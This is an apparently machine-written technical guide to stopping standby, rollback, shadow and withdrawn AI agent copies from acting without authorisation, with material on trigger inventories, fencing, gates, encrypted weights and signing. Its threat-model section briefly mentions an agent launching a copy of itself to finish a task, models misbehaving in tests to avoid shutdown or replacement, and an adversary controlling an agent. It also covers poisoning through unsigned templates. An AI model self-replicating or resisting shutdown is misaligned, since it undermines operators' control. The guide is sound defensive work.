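# Keeping standby and rolled-back AI models from acting on their own

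## What standby, rollback and withdrawn copies are, and what one needs in order to act

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read files, send messages, change records or move money. An organisation that depends on an agent often keeps several copies of it. Each copy is a set of model weights (the numbers that training produced) and the software needed to run them. One copy does the work. Others wait in case it fails, preserve an older version in case the new one goes wrong, or stay in storage after the organisation has withdrawn them. These other copies should do nothing until someone with the authority to do so puts them to work. Ensuring this takes some care, because a spare is of little use unless it is nearly ready to run, and the timers, queues and retries that give agents their tasks often do not distinguish between copies.

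Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay supplier invoices. Version 8 of the agent is the active copy, the one authorised to make payments. A second copy of version 8, the standby, waits in another data centre in case the first fails. The company also keeps version 7 so that it can go back if version 8 proves faulty. If the standby starts paying alongside the active copy, suppliers may be paid twice. If version 7 starts paying, it may follow rules the company has dropped.

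### Why organisations keep copies that should not work

A business that cannot wait for failed equipment to be repaired needs a second system. *Disaster recovery options in the cloud*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, sorts the options. The cheapest is to store backups and rebuild everything after the failure. With a "pilot light", the data stays live but the application servers are off, and nothing can answer a request until a person or a script turns them on. A warm standby runs all the time at reduced size and can take requests at once. A hot standby is a complete second system that receives no user traffic until the first one fails.

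New versions fail too, sometimes in ways that tests miss. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to its GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025, and by April 27 it was clear that the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The next day the company began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For agents, AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* sets a target of under five minutes for restoring a known-good version, on a person's approval or an automatic alarm. Operators have to choose that version deliberately, because the one before the faulty release may have been live for only an hour.

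Copies with no further job also tend to be kept. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault, who runs agentic services at the technology firm Concentrix, advises operators to deactivate a retired agent without fully removing it, so that they can bring it back quickly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least the lifetime of the company. Models can also be withdrawn for reasons other than a fault. Anthropic suspended two models for all users on June 12, 2026, because of US export controls, and restored them on July 1, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Deleting a copy would prevent it from acting, but organisations have good reasons not to delete. They can still avoid leaving retired agents running, with their permissions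 intact, long after their replacement, a mistake that AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* describes.

### The kinds of copy

Copies differ in how much setup they need before they can do a first task. A copy stored only as weights is a set of files, and someone has to find hardware, load the files and start the software before it can answer anything.

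Serving software, the program that holds the weights in memory and computes the model's output, can also run without its weights. vLLM's *Sleep Mode*, the manual for a feature of one such program, describes two levels of sleep. At level 1 the server moves the weights from the graphics processor to the machine's ordinary memory. At level 2 it discards them and keeps only the surrounding state. A single network call wakes the server from level 1, while a server at level 2 needs a further call to reload the weights. These calls are available only in a development mode, and the manual warns operators not to expose them to users. In llmux, which shares hardware among several models, an ordinary request that names a sleeping model wakes it without a separate wake call, according to Docs.rs' *llmux 0.5.0*. "Asleep" therefore describes where the weights are and does not imply a restriction on what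 the copy can do.

A copy whose weights are already loaded will answer the first request that reaches it. Warm and hot standbys are such copies, and the company's second version 8 is one.

A shadow copy runs alongside the active copy and receives a duplicate of the live requests so that its operators can compare the two copies' answers. In AWS's *Shadow tests*, the caller gets only the active model's response, and the operator logs or discards the other. Withholding the shadow copy's response is enough if the model only answers questions, but an agent also calls tools while working out its answer, and discarding the answer does not undo those calls. Statsig's *Shadow deployment*, a software company's guide, warns that emails and payments then go out twice. *Shadow Mode for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends connecting the shadow copy's tools to imitation or read-only services. If the invoice company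 tested a version 9 on duplicated invoices and left it connected to the bank, version 9 would pay every invoice again.

A rollback copy is an older version kept so that it can go back into service. A withdrawn copy is a version taken out of service, for example because a rollback replaced it. When the invoice company returns from version 8 to version 7, version 7 changes from the rollback copy to the active one, and version 8 becomes a withdrawn copy. Both terms describe why a copy is kept, and either kind may be in any state from stored files to a loaded server. They need separate names because people use "rolled-back" for both. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "rolled back last week's GPT‑4o update", meaning the version it removed, but its later account describes a rollback to the previous version, the one it restored.

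Rollback in this sense changes which version does the work but does not undo past actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, also uses the word for correcting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing a payment or deletion. Restoring version 7 does none of these, so the payments version 8 made still stand.

### The parts of an agent

Together, the weights and the serving software turn input text into output text. They change nothing outside until a program called a harness connects them to tools, files and accounts and carries out the model's calls. For example, when the model produces a request to pay an invoice, the harness contacts the payment service. The harness also supplies the standing instructions, or prompt, and the list of tools. Memory holds what the agent recorded during earlier tasks. Credentials are the keys and tokens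 that identify a caller to a service. A trigger is anything that gives a copy work, such as a schedule, a queue message, a routed request, a retry or another agent.

Copies often share some of these parts. The two copies of version 8 may use one invoice queue, one memory store and one bank key. If an engineer stops the serving software in the first data centre, all three remain available to whatever starts next.

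Going back to an older version raises a related difficulty, because the parts change at different times. tianpan.co's *The Rollback That Couldn't* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, describes an agent whose operators restored the previous week's prompt. That prompt referred to a tool that another team had since renamed. The memory store was full of summaries in the newer prompt's format, and the agent, running on the older prompt, treated them as instructions from the user. The operators were running a combination that nobody had tested. The post offers no measurements, but the mechanism is easy to check in any system where prompts, tools and memory have separate histories. A rollback copy should therefore include a record of every part it needs, not only the weights.

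Copies with identical files can also have different permissions. The active version 8 and its standby match byte for byte, but only one of them may make payments. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore distinguishes an agent's content, an installed instance of it, and the authority that instance currently holds. In the paper's protocol, a restored old version counts as a new instance and needs a new authorization decision. It does not regain its earlier permissions or any budget it had already spent.

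### What an effect needs

An effect is a change outside the agent, such as a payment, a sent message or a database write. An agent can cause an effect only when all four of these are present: a running copy, a trigger, a credential, and a service that accepts the request. The table applies this to the invoice company, assuming nobody has taken special precautions.

| Copy | Running? | Trigger | Credential | Would the payment service accept? |
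|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 8, active | Yes | Invoice queue | Bank key | Yes |
| Version 8, standby | Yes, loaded and waiting | None until a request or retry reaches the second data centre | Often the same bank key | Yes |
| Version 7, stored for rollback | No | Old schedules may still exist | Its old key may still work | Yes |
| Version 9, shadow | Yes | Every invoice, in duplicate | Whatever its operators gave it | Yes, unless they connected it to a test service |
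| Version 8, just withdrawn after a rollback | Until somebody stops it | Half-finished tasks | Still valid until revoked | Yes |

The last column is the same in every row, so a service that checks only the key cannot distinguish the copies. Whether a copy can act therefore depends on the other three columns. The standby has everything it needs except a request.

A copy can meet the credential condition without holding the credential itself, if an intermediary that holds the key accepts its request and makes the call for it. The copy has to be running when it makes a request, but the effect may come much later. If version 7 scheduled a payment to a supplier for the last day of each month, the payment service will keep making that payment after version 7 is switched off.

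Whether a payment can be stopped depends on the stage it has reached. The model proposes it, the harness sends it to the company's payment service, and the payment service hands it to the bank. The company can still drop the payment while the instruction is in its own service. If the bank accepts no cancellations, the handover to the bank is the commit point, the moment after which the agent's side can no longer take the effect back. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, make the corresponding point about revocation, which means declaring a credential or grant invalid before it expires. Revoking the agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted. Stopping that request takes the cooperation of the service carrying it out.

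A company that wants to decide at the commit point needs a gate, a separate program that every effect must pass through and that can block it. Here the gate would sit in front of the bank connection and check a record of which copy is active. It helps only under complete mediation, which means that no effect can reach a service without going through the gate. One forgotten script with its own bank key breaks that condition. Zhou and Zhang add that agents make the condition harder to meet, since a single action may set off further effects through tools, other agents and outside services.

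The gate also needs a rule for when it cannot reach its record. A gate that fails closed refuses an action when the information needed to approve it is missing. A fault in the record would then stop all payments, which run at 20 a minute, even if the active copy is working properly.

### Two requirements

"Inactive copies should not act" means meeting two requirements, and a system can meet either one while breaking the other.

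The activation requirement is that no copy starts work without an authorised activation. Work includes reading and planning as well as causing effects. An authorised activation is a decision that names the copy, comes from a person or program entitled to make it, and is still in force when the copy starts. An automatic alarm can be given the authority to activate a copy, as in AWS's rollback guidance, and the activation is then authorised even if the alarm is false. A shadow copy also needs an activation, which lets it read and plan but not cause effects.

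The effect requirement is that every accepted effect comes from the copy authorised at its commit point. For example, let A(t) be the copy authorised to pay invoices at time t, with at most one such copy at any time. The copy that requested an accepted payment e must be A(t(e)), where t(e) is the payment's commit point. If no copy is authorised at that moment, as may happen halfway through a changeover between copies, the service must not accept the payment.

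A network failure shows why the activation requirement is not enough. Suppose the first data centre loses contact with the company's control systems but stays connected to the bank. The company concludes that the active copy has failed and activates the standby. Both copies started with proper authorisation, and both now pay invoices. The activation requirement covers only starts, so it does not cover a copy that started legitimately and has since lost its authority. The effect requirement does, and engineers meet it by fencing, which makes it impossible for a replaced copy to cause effects.

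The effect requirement has gaps too. Suppose an old schedule starts version 7, which reads the suppliers' bank details and works through the queue, but the gate refuses every payment. No wrongful effect has occurred, yet a copy that should be idle has handled confidential data and used the company's computers. The requirement also doesn't cover whether a payment is correct, so the authorised copy can pay the wrong supplier, or the same supplier twice, without violating it.

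Zhu and Wang prove a stronger form of the effect requirement, in which each accepted effect belongs to exactly one active instance and the combined authority of all instances stays within a fixed limit. The proof assumes, among other things, complete mediation, authentic records and a durable store for the current state. It does not cover effects that bypass the check or the reversal of anything already done. Their prototype does not verify who is calling, so an operator would have to add that. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about outdated permissions, under similar conditions. Neither result applies to a company that has not found every route to its bank.

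### The trade-off with fast recovery

The less ready a copy is to act, the longer it takes to step in. AWS's *Defining your DR strategy* gives a recovery time of less than 24 hours when only backups are kept. A 24-hour stop would leave the invoice company with 28,800 unpaid invoices, and a five-minute rollback would leave 100. In introducing its sleep feature, vLLM (2025) reports that loading a model on demand takes from 30 to more than 100 seconds, which would leave from 10 to more than 33 invoices unpaid. Keeping two models loaded avoids the wait but needs twice the graphics memory.

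For this company, an invoice paid two minutes late does little harm, while a duplicate payment has to be noticed and recovered, so a standby whose weights are not loaded may be the better choice. The choice would be different for an agent that handles emergency calls, where a delay matters more.

An operator can often avoid the choice by withholding a credential or a record entry instead of the weights. A standby can keep its weights loaded but hold no valid credential until the changeover, or it can have everything except an entry in the gate's record. Either way, it lacks one of the four things required for an effect, and supplying the missing item involves far less data than loading a model. Recovery then depends on the system that issues the credential or keeps the record. If that system is in the data centre that has just failed, the standby remains safe but cannot take over.

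### Three assumptions about what goes wrong

How strong the controls must be depends on what the operator expects to go wrong. The mildest assumption is a fault or a mistake, such as a schedule that nobody deleted, a wrong routing rule, or an engineer restarting the wrong server. In that case, nothing in the system is working against the controls, and any version number a copy reports is correct. A check inside the harness that compares this number with a record before starting a task prevents many of these problems.

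Such a check is much weaker against a model that pursues its task beyond its instructions. The model need not be hostile. An agent told to clear the backlog by evening might launch a second copy of itself if its harness gives it the means. Anthropic has reported that some models misbehaved in tests to avoid shutdown or replacement. The controls then have to be somewhere the agent cannot change them. Zhu and Wang design for an extreme version of this case, in which the adversary controls the agent's planning, code, memory policy and configuration, keeps old credentials and can restore any earlier version. They assume the adversary cannot rewrite the committed records or bypass every checkpoint.

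An outside attacker who steals the bank key can send payment requests from any program, so keeping version 7 inactive does not stop them. The attacker may also steal the weights, take over the account that launches copies, or plant instructions in an invoice for the active copy to read. In that last case, the payment comes from the authorised copy and meets both requirements. If the attacker takes over the gate, the effect requirement fails, whatever state the copies are in.

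## Finding and closing the triggers that could set an inactive copy to work

Most triggers that could start an idle copy are outside it. An engineer who shuts down version 7 sees its server and files, but the finance team may own the nightly schedule that starts it, and an accounting supplier's software may be set up to call it when an invoice arrives. The operator therefore needs a written inventory of every way each inactive copy could receive work.

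### Drawing up the inventory

The first step is to list the copies that are on the machines and in storage, because the deployment record shows only what engineers meant to install. The next step is to search for triggers in the settings of both the copies and the systems that could call them. A copy's settings show which queues it reads, which timers it has and which addresses it listens on. The settings of schedulers, gateways and other agents show what they call.

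Searching for triggers in only one service misses some of them. In Lambda, an AWS service that runs code when an event arrives, the link between a queue and a piece of code is a record stored in Lambda. Other services call the code directly, as AWS's *How Lambda processes records from stream and queue-based event sources* explains, so an engineer who lists only Lambda's records will miss those triggers.

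The record for each trigger should include where it is, who owns it, how to switch it off, and what shows that it is off. A setting marked "off" is weak evidence because it shows what somebody chose, and the system may behave differently. An event that would normally start the copy but doesn't is much stronger evidence.

Schedules can be in a platform's scheduler, in a server's operating system, or in a file stored with the copy. Microsoft says a background job in Azure, its cloud platform, can keep its schedule in a settings file in the job's own folder. Restoring an old version's files may therefore restore its schedule too. Operators can delete or pause the schedule, wait for the next due time, and check the run history to see whether the job ran. Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments*, the manual for a service that starts agents at set times, describes records that help with this check.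 The service lists upcoming run times, and each run's record shows the agent's version and whether a schedule or a person started it. Pausing stops only future scheduled runs, so tasks already under way continue and a person can still start one by hand. A job set for 2 a.m. also does not run on the night when local time skips that hour, so a missing run that night does not show that the schedule is off.

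An operator can find which copies a queue could trigger by listing its subscribers. According to AWS, a Lambda queue link is on by default, and switching it off pauses both polling of the queue and calls to the code. If the link names a particular version, it will keep feeding version 7 after version 8 has taken over. AWS notes that a deleted link may take several seconds to disappear, and at 20 invoices a minute an inactive copy could make a payment or two in that time. A test message proves little while the active copy reads the same queue, because the active copy may have taken it first. The operator can rule this out by stopping the active copy's reader for a minute and checking that the message stays in the queue.

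Retries can send work to an inactive copy, and they are easy to overlook because they happen only after a request fails. Operators can search the calling programs for retry settings and lists of alternative addresses, and remove the inactive copy's address from them. They can then make a test request fail on purpose and trace where the second attempt goes.

A webhook is a web address that an outside service calls when something happens, such as a supplier uploading an invoice. To remove this trigger, the operator deletes the registration in the outside service's settings and has that service send a test event, which should leave no entry in the inactive copy's access log. Traffic rules in the load balancer or gateway divide requests between versions. A version may also have its own address, which stays open even when the version's share of traffic is set to zero, so the operator sends a request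 straight to that address and confirms that it fails.

Automatic scalers add servers when load rises, and failover controllers start a replacement when a health check fails. Operators should find out which versions each may launch and remove withdrawn copies from the list. They should then raise the load, or make a health check fail, on a test system and see what starts. The standby should stay on the failover controller's list because the controller's job is to start it. Its entry should record the conditions for a start and who approved them.

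A configuration flag is a setting, or a field in a message, that selects which code runs. Operators should search every installed version for code that reads the flag. They can close this trigger by removing the old code or, if a rollback copy needs that code, by no longer using the flag's name for anything else. They should also repeat the search on every server and check that live messages no longer carry the old flag.

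Other agents may have the copy in their tool lists, and people may have a "run" button for it. Operators can close these triggers by removing the copy from the tool lists, withdrawing permission to run it, and confirming that an attempt from an ordinary account fails. Commands that wake a sleeping server also belong on the list of triggers, although closing them is a matter of launch control.

Each of these tests passes when the inactive copy does nothing, which is also what happens if the test is broken. Testers should therefore run each one on the active copy first and confirm that the copy starts work.

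### Knight Capital, August 2012

A costly example involved trading software with no AI model in it. Knight Capital, an American broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router filled customers' orders by sending smaller orders to the exchanges. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the router still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used to count the shares traded and stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest the old code, which could no longer stop by itself.

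In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one.

The programme opened on August 1. Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges even though another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete. The old code had all four things it needed to have an effect: a running server, a trigger, the router's existing access to the markets, and exchanges that accepted its orders.

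From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

While looking for the fault, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, in effect rolling them back, and made things worse. Those servers still had Power Peg and were still receiving flagged orders, so Power Peg began to run there too. Staff who suspect a new version should stop its incoming work before they restore an old one, particularly if nobody has checked how the old one will handle that work.

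In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million and later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the regulator's charges, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

The configuration-flag step of the inventory would have caught the fault. A search of all eight servers for code that reads the flag would have shown that one still connected it to Power Peg. The search had to cover the servers themselves because Knight's staff believed that the new code was on all of them. The SEC similarly concluded that a written procedure for a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server and averted the events. It also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That control, which an inventory would not have provided, might have limited the damage from a trigger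 that everyone had missed.

The same mistake is easy to make with invoices. Suppose version 7 immediately pays any invoice marked "priority", and the developers of version 8 reuse that mark for invoices that a person must review first. If version 7 ever starts, it will pay those invoices without review.

### Idle versions that still take work

Some cloud platforms keep the old version running beside the new one. In Azure Functions, Microsoft's service for running small programs in response to events, each version occupies a "slot". Operators load a new version into a staging slot and swap it with the one in production. The previous version keeps running in the staging slot, so operators can swap it back immediately. Microsoft's *Azure Functions deployment slots* lists this as an advantage. Microsoft calls staging slots "live apps" and tells operators to secure them like production. A new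 slot starts with all of production's settings, which may include the connection to a live queue, and every slot scales to the same number of workers as production.

One operator described the consequence in *After Swap Azure Function with CosmosDBTrigger Continues Firing On Slot*, a question on Microsoft's support forum about a program that reacted to changes in a database. After a swap, the old version in the staging slot kept receiving the changes, and the new version received them only when the operator stopped that slot. Dongyong Li, a Microsoft employee, explained in 2023 that the swap redirects web requests and does not control this kind of trigger. A program with this trigger fetches changes from the database itself, and the version that starts first takes control of the feed of changes.

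Li proposed switching the function off in the staging slot, or giving each slot a separate record of its progress through the feed. Only the first option works for payments, because with separate records both versions would process every change. The "off" setting also has to stay with the slot, because Azure moves ordinary settings with the version during a swap. Otherwise the new version would arrive in production switched off, and the old one would go into staging switched on.

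Timers raise the same problem, and Microsoft's *How to disable functions in Azure Functions* describes disabling timed functions in slots as a common way to keep two versions from running at once. The platform then ignores the event that would start the function, but anyone with the app's master key can still run it. Microsoft also warns that on Linux the setting does not work for functions with a hyphen in their name, so a function named "pay-invoices" would still run on its timer.

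Stopping the surrounding application may not be enough either. A user reported in *Stop azure deployed time triggered webjob*, another question on the forum, that Azure's control panel showed a scheduled job as deleted when it was not, and that jobs kept running after the user had stopped the application. The technical blog post *Failed to run WebJob* confirms that background jobs can outlast the application and names a separate setting that stops them. An application may also go idle after 20 minutes without requests, and its jobs may stop with it, according to Microsoft. An engineer who checks at that point would see no activity, but the copy's continuous jobs could resume when the next request arrives.

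A lock that stops two copies from running at the same time may still let the wrong one run. In Durable Functions, an extension for jobs with many steps, a main application and its standby can share one store of work. Microsoft's *Disaster recovery and geo-distribution in Durable Functions* explains that the first to start takes a lease that keeps the other from processing that work. If both restart after a power cut, the standby may start first and take the work.

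An operator may also keep an old version running on purpose to finish its jobs, some of which last for days. One method in Microsoft's *Zero-downtime deployment for Durable Functions* sends new jobs to the new version while the old one finishes those it has begun. The operator's router removes the old version once those jobs are done. Until then, the old version needs an authorisation that covers those jobs and expires when they finish. If jobs are short, the operator can avoid running both versions at once by waiting until no jobs are pending or running before switching.

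Azure Logic Apps, which runs business workflows, turns off the component that hands out work in every slot except production, according to Microsoft's *Set up deployment slots to enable zero downtime in Azure Logic Apps*. An old workflow therefore cannot take work by accident, but operators also cannot test a new one in its slot before swapping it into production.

None of these reports involves an AI agent, but the triggers start whatever program the operator connects to them, so a harness installed in a slot would receive the same timers and messages as any other program.

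### Why deleting an agent leaves its triggers behind

An agent's dashboard entry usually contains its name, instructions and tools. The agent's schedules and queue subscriptions are separate records, often in other services, that point to the agent by name or address. Deleting the entry removes these records only if the platform's designers linked them to it. For code in Lambda, AWS's *DeleteFunction* documentation directs operators to delete queue links with a separate command, and any other trigger in the service where they set it up.

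Agent platforms differ in how closely they link an agent to its triggers. Microsoft says that when an administrator deletes an agent in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, the agent's identity is deleted too. But triggers for these agents have often been in Power Automate, a separate Microsoft product for automated workflows. One user, 이 (2025), reports in *Inquiry about Solutions for Event Trigger-Related Issues in Copilot Studio* having accidentally deleted a trigger in Copilot Studio while its workflow still existed in Power Automate. In Anthropic's scheduling service, archiving or deleting an agent archives its schedule in the same operation. According to Anthropic, an operator has to interrupt a running session before archiving it.

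A leftover trigger does nothing while no program has the name it calls. It works again if somebody restores the agent or gives a replacement the same name, and a rollback may do either. A queue also keeps its messages while the agent is inactive. If version 7's old queue has collected invoices for a month, version 7 will start on all of them as soon as it is restored, including those that version 8 has already paid. Anthropic's schedules avoid this problem because they do not make up missed runs when they resume after a pause.

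Evidence on how organisations retire agents in practice is thin, and much of it comes from companies that sell a remedy. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* is an opinion article from Sprinto, a company whose compliance software includes a register of AI systems. According to the article, operators typically retire an agent by deleting it from the dashboard, which leaves behind scheduled jobs, tasks partly handed over to other agents, and working credentials. The article gives no figures, but the platform manuals support its account of how deletion leaves these behind. It proposes a retirement record that shows when the operator disabled the agent's identity and when anything last acted under that identity. If the second time is later, the agent is still active. This test works only if each copy has its own identity. If versions 7 and 8 share a bank key,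 every payment by version 8 would make version 7 look active.

### The invoice company's inventory

Suppose the company also still has version 6. Somebody deleted it from the agent dashboard last year, but its server software is still installed. The company searches for triggers and finds ten.

| Copy | Trigger | Where to find it | What to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 6, withdrawn | Webhook from the accounting supplier | The supplier's settings page | Delete the registration | A test event leaves no entry in version 6's log |
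| Version 6, withdrawn | Automatic scaler that may still launch it | The scaler's list of versions | Remove version 6 | A load test starts only version 8 |
| Version 6, withdrawn | Reporting agent that asks it about old invoices | The reporting agent's tool list | Remove the tool | The reporting agent's test call fails |
| Version 7, rollback | Nightly schedule for overdue invoices | The finance team's scheduler | Delete the schedule | Two due times pass with no run |
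| Version 7, rollback | "Priority" mark, which means "pay at once" to version 7 | The code of versions 7 and 8 | Give version 8 a mark with a new name | A day's messages contain no old mark |
| Version 7, rollback | Engineers' "run" button | The platform's permission list | Limit it to the people who approve rollbacks | An ordinary account's attempt fails |
| Version 8, standby | Retry that goes to the second data centre | The upload portal's settings | Remove the second address | A forced failure returns to the first data centre |
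| Version 8, standby | Its own web address, despite a zero share of traffic | The gateway's rules | Block the address until a changeover | A direct request fails |
| Version 8, standby | Failover controller | The controller's health checks | Leave on, and record the conditions and who approved them | A drill on a test system starts it only under those conditions |
| Version 9, shadow | Subscription to duplicated invoices | The queue's list of subscribers | Leave on, with tools connected to a test bank | A test invoice appears only in the test bank |

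The last two triggers stay on because the copies need them. Any other listed trigger counts as open without evidence that it is off, even if an engineer remembers switching it off.

### How the inventory goes stale

A rollback to version 7 immediately makes the inventory out of date, because the triggers that lead to version 8 in either data centre now need closing. Entries that name a version and a place are more likely to stay accurate than entries that refer only to "the standby".

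Staff can also bring back what they removed. According to the timetable in Microsoft's *Power Automate* (2026), owners of a deleted workflow have, since July 30, 2026, been able to restore it themselves for 21 days. An inventory entry that records such a deletion needs a second check after the 21 days. Platforms also change where triggers are built. A Microsoft notice republished by itelio set July 30 for a preview that builds triggers into Copilot Studio itself, while those built in Power Automate keep working. An inventory that lists only one of the two products will be incomplete.

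A recovery drill can leave behind test data that a live system later uses. In October 2011, less than a year before the Power Peg failure, Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test. One of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million, according to the SEC. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and put new limits on that one system, but it did not ask whether other systems could fail in a similar way.

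An agent may add triggers itself. If the harness includes a scheduling tool, version 8 can schedule a job for next week without any engineer editing a configuration file. That job may still be scheduled after version 8 is no longer the active copy.

The company should repeat its searches after every deployment, swap, rollback and drill, and at regular intervals in between, and compare the results with the previous inventory. It should switch off any new trigger that has no owner who can explain it. The searches cover only the systems that the company knows to search, so they would miss a timer that an engineer set up on a personal laptop.

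## Controlling who can load, launch or wake a copy

A trigger that the inventory missed does no harm if the copy it calls cannot start. A program that starts version 7 has to read its stored weights, find a machine and start the software, and the company can put a check at each step. The checks apply to every attempt, whether from a forgotten timer or an engineer who typed the wrong version number. A standby with its weights already in memory has passed these steps, so the company has to control the command or request that would activate it.

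### Encrypted weights and the release of the key

The company can encrypt the stored weights and keep the key in a separate service. That service needs evidence about the machine requesting the key, and hardware attestation can supply that evidence. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which the machine's administrators cannot read. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the software it loaded there.

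To start version 7, a machine first loads the launcher, the program that starts copies, into the protected area. The processor signs a statement containing a hash of the launcher and its configuration, a short fingerprint that changes if either one changes. The key service checks the signature, compares the hash with its approved configurations, and looks for a current authorisation to start version 7 on that machine. If all three checks pass, it sends the key in a form that only the protected area can read. Part of this already exists in KServe, an open-source platform for running models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that the KServe program that downloads a model can recognise encrypted files and decrypt them inside a trusted execution environment.

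Each version should have its own encryption key. If all versions share one, the key that starts version 8 also opens version 7. With separate keys, the company can block new starts of version 6 by withholding its key. Destroying the key would make even forgotten backups of the encrypted files unreadable, but the company could then never restore version 6 from them.

The company cannot take back a key it has released. A launcher that saves the key, or writes the decrypted weights to disk, can start the copy again without requesting the key again. The approved configuration should prevent both. The key service also has to be available during a recovery, so it needs its own second site.

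Attestation at launch does not cover tools that an agent gains later, because connecting a new tool may leave the agent's program unchanged. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a certificate that names the model version and contains a hash of the tool list. A service recomputes the hash from the agent's current tools and denies access if it differs. For example, a version 7 agent approved only to read supplier records would lose its access if another team gave it a payment tool.

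### Signed files and a list of allowed versions

Encryption only limits who can read the files. So that the company can also check that they are the right ones, whoever releases a version computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes. At launch, a program recomputes the hashes and blocks the copy from starting if any differ. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating model files, describes Sigstore, a software-signing system that ties signatures to login identities and records them in a log. The company can search such a log for releases that nobody remembers approving.

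The signature should cover everything that shapes the copy's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and settings that operators leave unsigned even when they sign the weights. Signing the whole release bundle and checking it when the model runs prevents the attack. For version 7, the bundle would include the prompt, the tool list, the harness and the settings that name the bank connection.

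The signed files also have to be the ones that will run. Many operators run a compressed model, with each weight rounded to fewer bits, while the developer's signature covers only the original. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 popular collections of compressed models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. None recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it under the study's rules. In a trial on four of the collections, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. If the company compresses version 7 itself, it should sign the compressed files and record the conversion settings, so that it can later show that the rollback copy came from the weights it approved.

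A valid signature shows who released a copy and that nobody has changed it since. The company decides separately whether the copy may run today, and can record that decision in a signed list of allowed versions. Each entry would give the bundle's hash, the copy's role, the places where it may run and an expiry date. A rollback copy's entry would also require a current activation. The Update Framework's *Security*, from a project on secure software updates, recommends that trust expire unless someone renews it. If version 7's entry expires after 90 days, somebody has to decide whether to keep that version as the rollback copy. They should decide well before the date, because an entry that expires during an outage would block the recovery.

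### Rules in the launch system

Kubernetes, which KServe runs on, decides which machine in a cluster runs each program. Requests to start a program go through an admission stage, where a rule can reject any bundle that is not on the list. The rule applies to automatic scalers as well as engineers, because both launch copies through this stage.

An admission rule can check only what is in the request. Kliukovkin explains that the request usually gives an address for the weights, and another program downloads them after admission. If somebody replaces the files at that address, an approved request will load unapproved weights. Operators can avoid this by packaging the weights in the same format as a program and naming the package by its hash. The rule can then check the hash, and the machine downloads exactly the bytes that match it.

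Operators who keep weights as ordinary files need a signature check in the downloader. Kliukovkin has proposed one for KServe, where it is still under review. Its strict mode refuses to start the copy after any error, including a missing signature, because an attacker who controls the storage could delete the signature. Its warning mode starts the copy anyway, and Kliukovkin cautions against treating this mode as a security control. Even in strict mode, the check runs only once. Someone who can run commands beside the serving software may be able to change the files afterwards, and if only that software restarts, it reads them without a new check.

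Setting a copy's capacity to zero can also keep it off, depending on which setting is zero. A minimum of zero lets a scaler remove every server when there is no work and start one when a request arrives. A fixed count of zero lasts until a person or a script changes it. Some scalers treat a maximum of zero as "no limit". A quota is stronger than any of these because it still applies if somebody raises the count. If version 6's part of the cluster has a quota of zero graphics processors, the cluster rejects any launch there that requests one. An engineer can test this by setting the count to one and confirming that nothing starts.

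Someone still has to be able to change the list and the quota. The Update Framework recommends requiring signatures from several keys, so that one stolen key is not enough. The company could give keys to three people and have the launcher accept a new list only if two of them have signed it. The launcher has to verify both signatures itself, because an approval recorded only in a ticket does not stop somebody who can run the launch command.

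If it took ten minutes to find a second approver at night, 200 invoices would go unpaid. To avoid this, two people can approve starting the standby in advance, with conditions and an expiry date, and the failover controller can then start it alone. A withdrawn copy is rarely needed urgently, so starting one can wait for a fresh approval.

### Genuine signatures on old versions

The company signed version 6 when that version was current, and the signature is still valid. An attacker who controls the storage could therefore put version 6 in place of version 8. A backup job that restores last year's files could do the same by accident. An up-to-date list of allowed versions would catch the substitution, but the list is also a signed file, and the signatures on an old edition that allowed version 6 are still valid.

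Anti-rollback protection uses a stored minimum number, the floor, which can only rise. Every release and every edition of the list has a number inside its signed contents, and the launcher refuses any whose number is below the floor.

Android phones need this protection because an attacker with temporary control of a phone could install an older, flawed release, restart the phone, and use the flaw to gain permanent control. The phone stores separate floors, the lowest release numbers it will accept, for different parts of its software, and keeps them where it can detect tampering. Before the phone starts, Android requires the number signed into each part to be at least as high as that part's floor.

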